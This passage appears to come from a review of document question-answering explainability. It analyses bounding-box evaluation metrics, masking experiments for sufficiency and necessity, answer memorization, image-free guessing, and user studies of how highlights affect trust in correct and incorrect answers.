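Many combinations satisfy this equation. If every box covers 70 percent of its reference region, z is 0. If 300 boxes miss completely and the others cover 83 percent on average, z is 15 percent. z reaches its upper limit of 30 percent, or about 590 answers, if all the other boxes cover their reference regions fully. If a box also counts as misplaced when it covers less than half of its reference region, the upper limit rises to 60 percent.

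CoExVQA's incorrect answers had a mean coverage of 0.13, so at least 74 percent of them came with a box that covered less than half of the reference region. This supports the authors' view that finding the region is the model's main weakness.

For correct answers, counting how many had zero, partial and full coverage would settle the question. It would also help to count how many of the zero-coverage boxes contained any text, since a blank box and a box on a second copy of the answer both score zero.

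### What a low region score can mean

Some correct answers probably have zero coverage because the reference region is wrong. If the 7.5 percent error rate from the manual check of CoExVQA's references applies to correct answers, about 150 of the 1,968 have a bad reference that even a perfect box would probably miss.

Ma and colleagues note that in another benchmark, ViDoRe V3, boxes drawn by different human annotators had an average IoU of only 0.50. CiteVQA uses the same threshold for a match, so a careful person drawing boxes freehand might fail about half the time.

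CiteVQA avoids this by using the parser's elements as references and telling models to box a whole paragraph or table. But a more precise box can score worse as a result. In a table with ten equal rows, a box around the one relevant row has an IoU of 0.1 with the table. A user would probably prefer that box, but it can pass only if the judge model accepts it.

IoU is still a better guide than these examples suggest. Feng and colleagues compared several measures with human labels for 190 regions, each marked as covered, imprecisely covered or not covered. IoU and coverage both followed the human labels closely, and the best judge models did only slightly better. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

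A lenient measure can hide a model's inability to locate the answer. In one DocScope example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew two large boxes over most of a table, which happened to include the right row. When the researchers gave it only the relevant pages, it drew a small box around the wrong row. GPT-5.4 did the same on a financial table. The large boxes had counted as correct, although apparently neither model could identify the right row.

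Repeated information can also cause scoring errors, because a model gets no credit for citing a valid source other than the one the annotators marked. Reviewers checked 150 cases from three models' DocScope output for evidence that the annotators had left out. In 10.7 percent of the cases, the page contained a second source that supported the answer, and in 2.7 percent it contained necessary evidence that the annotators had missed. Repeated information probably causes this problem more often in invoices.

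It is also unclear how well results on web PDFs apply to scanned letters and forms. Feng and colleagues kept only text-heavy documents of 35 to 100 pages and removed low-resolution scans by hand. DocVQA uses single scanned pages, so the task should be easier in that there is no need to find the right page, but poor print makes the text harder to read and locate. The forms that Sibue and colleagues used come from a collection of noisy scans, and BoundingDocs contains many business documents, so those two benchmarks are closer to DocVQA. Neither paper reports box scores by document type.

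## Experiments that hide parts of the page

To test whether a model needed a region to answer a question, researchers hide part of the page and ask the question again. If covering one line of an invoice changes the answer, the model probably depended on that line. Comparing the region with a reference shows only whether it is in the right place.

These experiments test whether a region is sufficient or necessary for an answer. Let f(x, q) be the model's answer to question q about page x. Let x[R] be the page with everything outside region R hidden, and x[−R] the page with only R hidden. Then

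R is sufficient if f(x[R], q) = f(x, q)

R is necessary if f(x[−R], q) ≠ f(x, q)

A region can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. For example, if an amount appears twice on the page, either copy may be sufficient, but neither is necessary. The word "Total" may be necessary for picking the right amount, but it isn't sufficient, because it doesn't contain the amount.

Both definitions compare the model's answer with its own earlier answer. Most published experiments compare it with the correct answer instead, which gives a different result when the model is wrong. A region that makes the model repeat its mistake explains the mistake well, but it counts as a failure under an accuracy score.

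A common objection is that masked pages look unlike the pages a model saw in training. A model may fail on a page that is three-quarters black because the input is unfamiliar, even if the evidence is still visible. This problem mainly affects tests of necessity, which treat a failure as a sign that the hidden region mattered. In a test of sufficiency, where only a small region is visible, a model that answers correctly can evidently cope with the unfamiliar input. But it may have guessed, so this test also needs a run with the whole page hidden.

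### Hiding everything outside the region

Souibgui and colleagues compared DocVXQA's masks with four other kinds of explanation. They turned each explanation into a mask, kept only the parts of the page that scored above a threshold, and had DocVXQA's fine-tuned network answer from what was left. Two of the four are raw attention, which comes from the last layer of Pix2Struct, and attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers.

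| Explanation used as a mask (threshold) | DocVQA: pixels kept | DocVQA: accuracy | PFL-DocVQA: pixels kept | PFL-DocVQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 0.51 | 100% | 0.57 |
| Raw attention (0.05) | 38% | 0.34 | 27% | 0.06 |
| Raw attention (0.10) | 20% | 0.20 | 17% | 0.04 |
| Attention rollout (0.00001) | 7% | 0.06 | 5% | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM (0.50) | 18% | 0.01 | 16% | 0.00 |
| ColPali heatmap (0.50) | 23% | 0.38 | 18% | 0.28 |
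| DocVXQA (0.70) | 23% | 0.38 | 22% | 0.43 |
| DocVXQA (0.80) | 11% | 0.30 | 13% | 0.33 |

With less than a quarter of the page visible, DocVXQA keeps about three quarters of its unmasked accuracy on both datasets. The comparison doesn't include a random mask, but one that kept 23 percent of the page would keep the answer about 23 percent of the time. The network answers 51 percent of DocVQA's questions correctly from full pages, so with a random mask it would answer roughly 12 percent correctly, far below DocVXQA's 38 percent.

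Grad-CAM scores 0.01, well below the 0.09 that the same estimate gives for a mask of its size. Either its highlights tend to miss the answer, or they cut the text into pieces that the network can't read. The comparison also favours DocVXQA, because the network was trained with DocVXQA's masks but not with the others.

The ColPali result shows that sufficiency isn't the same as faithfulness, because a region can be sufficient even if the model didn't use it when it first answered. For this comparison, the researchers gave ColPali the correct answer along with the question, and its heatmap carries no information about how Pix2Struct reaches an answer. Yet on DocVQA the heatmap did as well as DocVXQA's mask with the same share of pixels.

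EaGERS, which selects grid cells that match a written explanation, has the same limitation. Hormazábal and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers from the whole page with its answers from the selected cells.

| Visible part of the page | Exact match | ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 71.2% | 0.829 |
| 8 of 25 cells | 64.2% | 0.753 |
| 15 of 50 cells | 66.7% | 0.779 |
| 8 of 25 cells, with a 15 percent margin | 72.7% | 0.825 |
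| 15 of 50 cells, with a 15 percent margin | 74.5% | 0.833 |

If the method had picked 15 of the 50 cells at random, Qwen would probably have scored a little over 20 percent, so the selection clearly tends to find the answer. Qwen did slightly better with the best mask than with the whole page, even though it had no training on blacked-out pages of this kind, so unfamiliar masks evidently don't harm every model.

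The margin makes the best result less impressive. If it adds 15 percent of a cell's width or height on every side, 15 separate cells can cover about half of the page. The averages show a net gain of 3.3 points but not how many answers changed, and the mask may have corrected some and spoiled others. Even where the answers from the full and masked pages agree, the test shows only that the selected cells were enough for the masked-page answer. The full-page answer may have come from elsewhere on the page.

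### Supplying the true region

Indrehus and colleagues tested how well CoExVQA's decoder could read if the box were always right by replacing the predicted box with the reference region. They did this for the crop and mask versions, and for the two versions that use less compute and restrict the decoder only after encoding. The table gives the best ANLS for each, first with the whole network trained and then with only the decoder trained.

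| How the decoder receives the reference region | Whole network trained | Only the decoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Crop, enlarged to full size | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Mask over the rest of the page | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Only the patches near the region | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Attention limited to the region | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Ordinary Pix2Struct, which has to find the answer on the full page, scores 0.77. The crop version scores higher despite using far fewer patches, because it doesn't have to search the full page.

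Much of the gap between the crop and the mask comes from resolution. A short printed amount covers about 0.2 percent of the page, so it fills about one of the 512 patches when the model encodes the whole page. When the model receives an enlarged crop, the amount fills nearly all of them.

The results with only the decoder trained suggest that the model's unfamiliarity with masked pages matters too. Training the encoder as well doubles the mask version's score, from 0.27 to 0.54, but raises the crop version's by only 0.08. The encoder apparently has to learn to handle a page that is almost entirely hidden, while an enlarged line of text is still a picture of text. A model without this training could do badly on a sufficiency test even when the mask is in the right place.

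The score of 0.87 mostly measures transcription, because the reference region often contains only the answer. Some of the remaining errors come from the OCR matching, which misplaced a few of the reference boxes, rather than from the decoder.

### Hiding the highlighted patches

To test the other direction, Indrehus and colleagues altered the evidence heatmap of a trained CoExVQA model. They found the patches that scored highly both in this heatmap and in the retrieval heatmap used for training, set the evidence heatmap to zero at those patches, and then had the model predict a box and an answer. In a stronger version, they also set the patches' embeddings to zero, so that the network placing the box no longer received them. For comparison, they did the same to all the other patches.

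| Patches set to zero | Accuracy, heatmap only | Accuracy, heatmap and embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| A random half of the shared high-scoring patches | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| A random 90 percent of them | 0.289 | 0.257 |
| All of them | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| All other patches | 0.323 | 0.357 |

The researchers conclude that the model is faithful to its heatmap, and that "the decoder actively relies on the heatmap's spatial signal". But the masking affects only the choice of box, and the decoder reads the contents of that box from the original page image. If the box lands on a patch that the researchers set to zero, the decoder can still read the text there. The experiment therefore tests how the heatmap and embeddings affect the position of the box, not whether the decoder uses the text in the box. Accuracy falls because some boxes move away from the answer. Reporting the boxes'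 coverage after each kind of masking would have shown this effect directly.

When the researchers erased only the heatmap's high scores, 84 percent of the accuracy remained. The heatmap shown to users therefore has only a modest influence on where the box goes, which is consistent with the small gains from heatmap training in the gate experiments.

Even with the embeddings gone too, the model kept 52 percent of its accuracy, or roughly 870 correct answers out of 4,955 questions. There are several possible reasons:

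- The encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining embeddings may carry traces of the erased ones.
- The network may have learned where answers usually are, such as totals near the foot of an invoice.
- A box many times larger than the answer can include it by luck.
- The decoder may have guessed.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Guesses account for at most 17.5 percent of the questions in that run, and probably much less.

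Indrehus and colleagues reject the possibility of leftover information because accuracy falls sharply only when they mask nearly all the high-scoring patches. But leftover information could explain that pattern just as well. If neighbouring patches carry much of the same information, masking a random half of them should lower accuracy only slightly, and the sharp drop should come when hardly any are left.

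The comparison with the other patches is also less informative than it seems. Cleaning up the retrieval heatmaps had lowered the scores of blank areas, so the low-scoring patches must include much of the blank paper. Erasing them shouldn't hurt the results, and the slight improvement may come from having fewer wrong places to put the box. According to the paper, the high-scoring patches cover the main content of the page. If "top-k = 0.70", the setting for both maps, means 70 percent of the patches, the area shared by the two maps covers at least 40 percent of the page. The contrast may therefore be mostly between print and blank paper. A better comparison would erase an equal amount of text unrelated to the question.

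### Hiding what people looked at

*Human Eye-Tracking for Driving Explainability in DocVQA* (Llopart Enajas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tested regions based on where people looked. A camera recorded the gaze of 30 participants as they answered questions about 40 landscape pages from DocVQA. The words that enough participants had looked at formed a shared attention map for each page.

The model was VT5, which receives the page image and the words from OCR. The sufficiency test kept only the regions on the attention map visible, on a black background. The necessity test removed those regions instead. Both tests changed the OCR text to match the image, so the model couldn't read hidden words from the text.

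| Input | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 70.7% | 0.841 |
| Only what people looked at, plus the answer | 70.7% | 0.878 |
| Everything except what people looked at, plus the answer | 46.3% | 0.605 |

The answer stayed visible in every condition, so these experiments test only the context around it. They show that labels and headings help the model choose the right text, and that it often answers correctly without the ones people used. The study goes further, presenting the results as evidence that the information people used is both sufficient and necessary for the model. The sample is also small. The percentages match 29 and 19 correct answers out of 41 questions.

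The thesis also compared the participants' gaze with VT5's attention to each word. On whole pages that the model answered correctly, the rank correlation was only 0.18, and the model's five most-attended words included, on average, about one of the participants' top five. But the model did just as well when it could see only the participants' regions. If attention is even a rough guide to what the model uses, the model can answer from one set of words when it sees only those and rely on different words when it sees the whole page.

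With only the participants' regions visible, the correlation rose to 0.71 for correct answers and was 0.83 for the three wrong answers. The thesis interprets the rise for correct answers as the model adopting a more human strategy, but the rise is at least partly automatic, because the model can't attend to hidden words.

### Hiding the answer text

The most direct way to detect an answer that didn't come from the page is to erase the answer from the page and ask the question again. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) did this to study privacy. They used OCR to find every occurrence of the answer on pages the models had seen in training, and covered each one with a white box. They then checked about 5,400 questions by hand and kept 4,654, removing those where the answer was still visible or easy to work out, such as a total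 below a list of amounts.

A correct answer to one of these questions could come from memory or from a good guess. To separate the two, the researchers trained a second model of each kind without the test questions. They counted an answer as remembered if the model that had seen the question in training could produce it and the other couldn't. In symbols, if E and G are the sets of answers that the two models recover, the remembered answers are

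M = E − G

Chance differences between two training runs could distort this count. The researchers therefore also trained models on 50 different selections of the data, with each question included in 25 and left out of the other 25. They calculated

memorization score = P(correct with the answer hidden, question in training) − P(correct with the answer hidden, question not in training)

Most of the 4,654 answers scored zero because no model could recover them. Most answers in M had positive scores that came almost entirely from the models trained on the question, so the simpler method seems to pick out remembered answers.

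At its highest resolution, Donut memorized 63 answers (1.4 percent). As the resolution fell, the number rose to 109, 168 and finally 756 (16 percent). When the model can't read the text, memorizing the answer is the easier way to reduce the training loss. This may be relevant to CoExVQA, which also works at low resolution. But its published scores come from validation questions, so memorized training answers can explain little of its measured accuracy.

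The researchers also removed more of the page to see what triggered the memory.

| Input, with the original question | Answers recovered by Donut | Answers recovered by Pix2Struct |
|---|---|---|
| The page without the answer | 63 | about 94 |
| The page without any text | 26 | 27 |
| An unrelated page without the answer | 4 | 21 |
| A plain black, white or average-coloured image | 0 | 0 |

The models could therefore sometimes recover the answer from the question alone. When given the original page with an unrelated question, they produced none of the answers they had learned for that page. Rewording the original question also reduced the number of answers they recovered.

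The last two rows of the table are relevant to the objection about unfamiliar inputs. Neither an unrelated page nor a plain image provides evidence for the answer, but Pix2Struct recovered 21 answers with the unrelated page and none with the plain image. Pinto and colleagues suggest that plain images may be too unlike the training data. A model that fails on a plain image might therefore still produce the same answer from memory when it sees an ordinary page, and a test that uses only plain images would miss this.

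Among the models that hadn't seen the questions, Donut and Pix2Struct correctly guessed page, table and figure numbers, and the names of organisations that appear often in the dataset. PaLI-3, a larger model with broader training, also used general knowledge, for example by expanding an acronym to fit the topic of the page. It guessed more answers correctly when the researchers removed all the text than when they removed only the answer. When other text remained on the page, it tended to answer with some of that text. The same model may therefore guess correctly when its answer region is blank but answer incorrectly when the region contains the wrong line.

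Tito and colleagues tested memory on documents the model hadn't seen, which is closer to everyday use. They trained VT5 on invoices and then asked it for the provider's name on other invoices, after removing every clue to the name from the image and the OCR text. Some of these invoices came from providers in the training data and some from new ones.

| Model | Providers in the training data | New providers |
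|---|---|---|
| Before training on the invoices | 0% | 0% |
| After training | 3.55% | 0.17% |
| After training, only answers with confidence of at least 0.9 | 4.66% | 0% |

The model occasionally named a familiar supplier from the layout and other details left on the page. An accountant who receives invoices from the same companies every month could get such answers, and they would look as confident as the rest.

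The effect is small, however. The earlier calculation of how often correct answers have misplaced boxes used guess rates of 5 and 40 percent, and this result is close to the lower rate. A misplaced box might still allow more guesses than this experiment did, because it could contain the kind of logo or email address that Tito and colleagues removed. With nothing hidden, the trained model answered 85.9 percent of questions correctly for familiar providers and 76.5 percent for new ones. Memory may explain some of that gap, but so may practice at reading familiar layouts.

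### Hiding the whole page

Researchers have long tested models on questions about photographs without showing them the photographs. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports such results by type of answer. The table compares a rule that always gives the most common answer for each question type, a model that receives only the question, and SAN, a model widely used at the time that receives both the question and the photograph.

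| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 71.3% | 31.9% | 8.9% | 35.1% |
| Question only | 79.1% | 33.7% | 28.8% | 48.2% |
| Question and photograph (SAN) | 78.5% | 33.5% | 44.5% | 55.9% |

The photograph helped only with the "other" answers. When Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data so that answers common in training were no longer common in the test, SAN's accuracy fell from 55.9 to 26.9 percent. These results show how much an overall average can hide, but they are weak evidence about guessing amounts on invoices, because numbers in photographs are mostly small counts.

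Much larger models still answer without seeing the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks with the images removed, without telling the models. They kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on average. The benchmarks cover medicine and general subjects, not scanned forms, and several are multiple-choice, which makes guessing easier.

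In a separate test with questions about images that didn't exist, the models confidently described visual details, such as licence plates and expiry dates, more than 60 percent of the time. Inventing a total on a bill would be the same kind of error.

A model's accuracy without the image can depend on the wording of the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. Experimenters who tell a model that the page is missing may therefore underestimate how often it would answer correctly without the page. Training on a dataset can also make guessing much easier. A small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat leading image models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark without seeing any X-rays.

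*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) covers ten subject areas, including documents. It tests each question with the correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same area and a wrong image from another area. In the last three cases, the standard models answered as if they had valid evidence 45 to 88 percent of the time. These answers include both correct and incorrect ones. In a separate check without images, at least one of five models correctly answered 46.1 percent of the questions, so no single model could have answered more than that correctly.

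Averages across subjects are a poor guide to documents. Depending on the subject, having the image raised accuracy by as little as 1.2 points or as much as 77.3. Ahmed and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain such differences. With A as the answer, Q the question and V the image, the best model that ignores the image has a training loss higher than the best possible loss by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

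Once the question is known, the information that the image adds about the answer can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. If the answer is an amount that could be any of 100,000 equally likely values, and the page settles which one, the image adds about 16.6 bits. Training therefore puts strong pressure on a model to read amounts from the page, but very little to read the meaning of a well-known acronym.

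It is harder to tell whether a model ignored an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone can't reveal this, so it treats its comparison of each model's responses with and without the image as indirect evidence. If the two answers match, the model didn't need the image to give that answer, but it may still have used it.

### The missing control: blank crops

None of these experiments measures how often CoExVQA's decoder could answer correctly without any text in its crop, and Indrehus and colleagues report no test that does. Such a test would need no new training. It would involve running the finished model as usual, replacing each predicted crop with blank paper of the same proportions, and counting the answers that are still correct.

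The available figures allow only a very rough estimate of the result. When given the reference region, the decoder produced exactly the right answer 78 percent of the time. If CoExVQA's average coverage of 0.37 means that 37 percent of its boxes contain the answer, and the decoder reads those boxes at the same rate, it would answer 29 percent of all questions correctly. Its actual accuracy is 33.5 percent. To make up the remaining 4.6 points, it would have to guess correctly on about 7 percent of the pages where the box misses the answer. But if it reads 90 percent of the well-placed boxes correctly, it needs almost no correct guesses. The estimate depends too heavily on the assumed reading rate to replace a direct test.

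Because blank images can understate what a model remembers, the control should include other crops without the answer.

| Crop given to the decoder | What a correct answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Blank paper | The question and training were enough |
| Text from an unrelated document, without the answer | The same, but with a more familiar input |
| Another part of the same page, without the answer | A logo, typeface or nearby text may also have helped |

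Blank crops are probably less unusual as input for CoExVQA than for Pix2Struct, since CoExVQA's own boxes sometimes land on blank paper. The other two kinds of crop need checking by hand, because they might contain the answer by chance or let a person work it out. Such cases are hard to judge. When Ahmed and colleagues had two people check a sample of responses, the two checkers disagreed on 46 of 140 with a wrong image from the same subject area, but on only 13 of 140 with a blank one.

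The results should then be counted separately for yes-or-no answers, years, company names, acronyms and amounts, as in the experiments with photographs. CoExVQA answers about 1,660 of the 4,955 validation questions exactly right. If 50 of those answers were still correct with a blank crop, that would be only 3 percent of the correct answers, but all 50 might be acronyms and company names. If none of 400 correct amounts stayed correct with a blank crop, the true rate for amounts would probably be below 1 percent, and a user could be fairly sure that a correct amount came from the crop.

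The control would be most useful for the correct answers whose boxes miss the reference region entirely. If the decoder gives the same answer from a blank crop, it probably didn't need the text in the box. If it gives the right answer only with the original crop, the box probably contains a second copy of the answer or some other useful text, and the reference region may be wrong.

General-purpose models that write coordinates need a different version of the experiment, because they receive the whole page. One could erase the contents of the box the model gave and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that region, perhaps because the page repeats the information elsewhere. If the answer changes, one would still have to erase a similar amount of unrelated text instead, to check that the change wasn't simply a response to missing text.

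## What users conclude from misplaced highlights

Someone checking an invoice sees an answer and a box, and can't rerun the model with a blank crop. They have to decide whether to accept the answer, reject it or read the page themselves. CoExVQA and DocVXQA both tested their highlights on people, but neither showed participants a right answer with a misplaced box.

### The CoExVQA study

Indrehus and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 17 unpaid volunteers, 11 of them students. The instructions explained the heatmap and the red rectangle, and said the model produces its answer from the information inside the rectangle "and nothing else". Each participant then worked through 12 examples.

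Six of the examples showed the model's answer with the heatmap and rectangle. Four of these answers were right and two were wrong, but participants didn't know the split. They judged whether the explanation was sufficient evidence and whether the answer was correct. The other six examples, again split four to two, left out the model's answer, and participants had to answer the question from the highlighted regions.

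| Measure | Model right (4 examples) | Model wrong (2 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shown: judged correct | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Answer shown: explanation judged sufficient | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Answer shown: confidence, out of 7 | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Answer shown: quality of the rectangle, out of 7 | 6.19 | 2.88 |
| Answer hidden: participant gave the correct answer | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Answer hidden: confidence, out of 7 | 6.40 | 3.35 |

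The paper concludes that the explanations help people verify answers without creating blind trust. In the first part of the study, participants accepted a wrong answer in only three of 34 judgements, which is encouraging. But if both wrong examples had obviously bad boxes, the rate would be low even if people are often fooled by a box on a believable line.

The study also had no comparison group that saw only the page and the answer, without a box. Such a group might have done just as well, since the page was visible behind the box and participants could have caught the errors by reading it.

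When the model was wrong, participants gave the correct answer in only five of 34 attempts, although the page was in front of them. They may have followed the instructions and used only the highlighted regions, or the highlights may have drawn them away from the right line, which would be a form of over-trust.

The authors point out that confidence was low in these cases, with a mean rating of 3.35. But the standard deviation was 2.53, which is large for a seven-point scale and means that at least 10 of the 34 ratings must have been 5 or higher. Only five attempts succeeded, so in at least five others the participant was fairly confident without having found the correct answer. Some of these participants may have been confident that the region contained no answer, which would have been sensible.

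In the closing questionnaire, participants agreed that the rectangle sometimes marked text that didn't support the answer (5.41 out of 7) and that the heatmap sometimes looked plausible but marked irrelevant areas (5.29). They also agreed that the highlighted regions matched what the model relied on (4.76). They couldn't observe this, so the rating probably reflects the instructions they were given.

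Participants also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong (5.76), which the authors cite as a sign that trust wasn't blind. Actual behavior can be quite different. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how often users of several chatbots opened the references beside an answer. ChatGPT's users were the most active, but they hovered over only about 22 percent of references and clicked on about 12 percent. Satisfaction was still high for most systems. Checking a box on the page takes less effort than checking a link, so people may check boxes more often.

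The main gap in the study is that all its bad examples had wrong answers. A participant who assumed that a bad-looking box meant a wrong answer would have done very well. But the same rule would lead them to reject "CHRIS", a correct answer that CoExVQA gave with a clipped box.

### Rating a mask when the answer is known

Souibgui and colleagues asked 42 people to rate masks for 10 document pages. For each page, participants saw the question, the true answer and four masks. They rated how confident they would be answering from the masked image alone ("context"). They also rated whether the mask explained the model's reasoning by containing all the necessary information and nothing else ("clarity").

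| Mask (threshold) | Context, out of 5 | Clarity, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention (0.25) | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Raw attention (0.50) | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| ColPali heatmap | 3.97 | 3.02 |
| DocVXQA (0.70) | 4.49 | 3.56 |

In a second study, 12 people compared DocVXQA's masks directly with ColPali's on 21 questions. They preferred DocVXQA's in 163 of the 252 comparisons, or 64.7 percent, and each of the 12 preferred them overall.

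These ratings measure plausibility. Someone who already knows that the total is $180,000 will look for that figure in the mask and feel confident when they find it. They can't tell whether they would have picked it out from the other amounts without knowing the answer. They also can't tell whether the model used it, because nothing they see depends on how the model reached its answer. The participants saw the true answer rather than the model's, so the study couldn't test whether a mask makes people accept a wrong answer.

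Participants rated ColPali's heatmap much higher than raw attention, even though the heatmap has no connection to how Pix2Struct answers and raw attention at least comes from inside the model.

### Two kinds of harm

A highlight can lead a user to accept a wrong answer by making it look supported, or to reject a right answer because the highlight is in the wrong place. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, call the first effect the "white-box paradox" and the second the "XAI halo effect", where XAI stands for explainable AI.

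Users often have good reason to doubt an answer with a misplaced box. CoExVQA's average coverage figures imply that when its box covers less than half of the reference region, at most 38 percent of its answers are correct, leaving aside the few that are partly correct. But for Qwen3.6-Plus on the CiteVQA benchmark, at least 57 percent of the answers without accepted evidence were good. A misplaced box is therefore a stronger reason to doubt CoExVQA's answer than Qwen's, but users cannot tell this from the box.

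### Accepting a wrong answer

The most direct evidence for the first harm comes from *HoT* (2025), which introduces highlighted chain-of-thought prompting. The model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then marks the same facts in its worked answer. In the user study, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw only highlighted answers, while others saw the same answers without highlights.

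| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept any answer. *HoT* argues that they would still help in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. If p is the share of the model's answers that are right, the change in the user's accuracy, in percentage points, is

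5.7p − 17.4(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above about 75 percent. CoExVQA's accuracy is 34 percent on DocVQA and 61 percent on PFL-DocVQA, so highlights with this effect would make its users less accurate. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, they would raise the user's accuracy from 78.2 to 81.5 percent. But the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted would also rise, from 2.8 to 4.5 percent. That could be a bad trade in an accounts department, where paying a wrong total may cost more than checking a right one twice.

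*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's national science agency, is closer to document question answering. In the study, 162 people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about wildlife research. The researchers made 30 percent of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

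The paper reports how often each group accepted an answer (A) and how often its judgement was correct (C). Because 30 percent of the answers were wrong, these figures give approximate rates for both harms. The share of wrong answers accepted is (A − C + 0.3) / 0.6, and the share of right answers accepted is (A + C − 0.3) / 1.4.

| Support | Average time | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
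|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 seconds | 60% | 2% |

People who read the written explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who saw paragraphs from the source were much more sceptical, and they rejected more right answers than people who had the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs weren't enough to confirm it.

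Like the paragraphs, a box on a page directs the user to the source, but it also marks one place as the answer. Users may take this as an endorsement, as they seem to have done with the highlights in *HoT*. A box may also have less effect when answers are short, as they typically are in DocVQA. In the Australian study, the type of support affected accuracy only for lists and summaries, not for short answers such as a location.

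Research on chatbots also suggests that sources and explanations have different effects. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less over-reliance. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes what is probably the same experiment and adds that sources made people more confident in their responses. Checking the sources helped them decide when to rely on an answer, but some over-reliance remained.

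Explanations can improve users' overall accuracy without helping them catch the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16 percent. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7 percent of the time with an explanation and 40.0 percent without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The content of the highlighted text also affects whether users accept an answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), many users who misjudged an answer had accepted it because the evidence looked plausible, although it didn't answer the question. In 30 to 35 percent of the errors, the evidence shared words with the question. One passage contained the correct number of teams, 15, but a phrase about 30 teams in the National League misled many users. A box that covers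 both the subtotal and the total of an invoice could cause the same mistake.

### Rejecting a right answer

There is less research on the second harm, and none of the experiments below used document pages. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some had no help, while others received correct advice from an AI system, either alone, with a correct explanation, or with an incorrect one.

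| Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8% |
| Correct advice, no explanation | 87.9% |
| Correct advice, correct explanation | 92.5% |
| Correct advice, incorrect explanation | 86.0% |

Accuracy was 6.5 points lower with incorrect explanations than with correct ones, but only 1.9 points lower than with no explanation, and the 1.9-point difference was not statistically significant. So incorrect explanations may have removed the benefit of a good explanation without making people much more likely to reject the advice.

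There was some sign of a longer-lasting effect. When Spitzer and colleagues later asked participants to explain how to tell the styles apart, those who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6 percent, against 62.4 percent for those who had received only the advice. Similarly, a clerk who often sees the right invoice total with a box on the wrong line might learn to look at that line, and then make mistakes when working without the model.

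Cabitza and colleagues found a larger effect with 22 students and 19 logic puzzles. When the AI's advice was right, students did significantly worse with a misleading explanation than with a good one. They were not significantly less confident, so they may not have noticed the problem. However, the good and misleading explanations apparently came with different puzzles, so differences in puzzle difficulty could explain some of the gap.

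The closest evidence on misplaced boxes comes from a medical study, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). In it, 85 doctors and medical students judged suggested findings on chest X-rays, and the suggestions were right 70 percent of the time. In one condition, participants also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap of the X-ray. Expert radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was, so the researchers could separate good explanations of wrong advice from poor explanations of right advice.

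When the quality of the heatmap didn't match the correctness of the advice, participants' accuracy fell by 4.9 percent compared with seeing no explanation. That figure combines losses from accepting wrong advice and from rejecting right advice, so it doesn't show how much came from the latter. The task also differs from reading a document. A doctor who distrusts the heatmap still has to interpret a difficult image, while someone who distrusts a box on an invoice can usually find and read the total. A misplaced box may delay them by only a few seconds, unless it marks a believable figure that they enter instead of the total.

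### A study with four conditions

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) suggests comparing bad explanations of correct answers with good explanations of incorrect ones. For documents, a study could pair both right and wrong answers with well-placed and misplaced boxes. For example, if the question asks for the total on an invoice with a subtotal of 400.00 and a total of 480.00, the study could show either number as the answer and draw the box around either one.

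| | Box on the total | Box somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers 480.00 | The box supports the answer | The box shows 400.00 or blank paper |
| Model answers 400.00 | The box shows that the answer is wrong | The box shows 400.00 and seems to confirm the answer, or shows blank paper |

The study would also need both answers without a box, to measure what the box changes. The two harms would then be

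false support = P(accept | wrong answer, box) − P(accept | wrong answer, no box)

false alarm = P(reject | right answer, misplaced box) − P(reject | right answer, no box)

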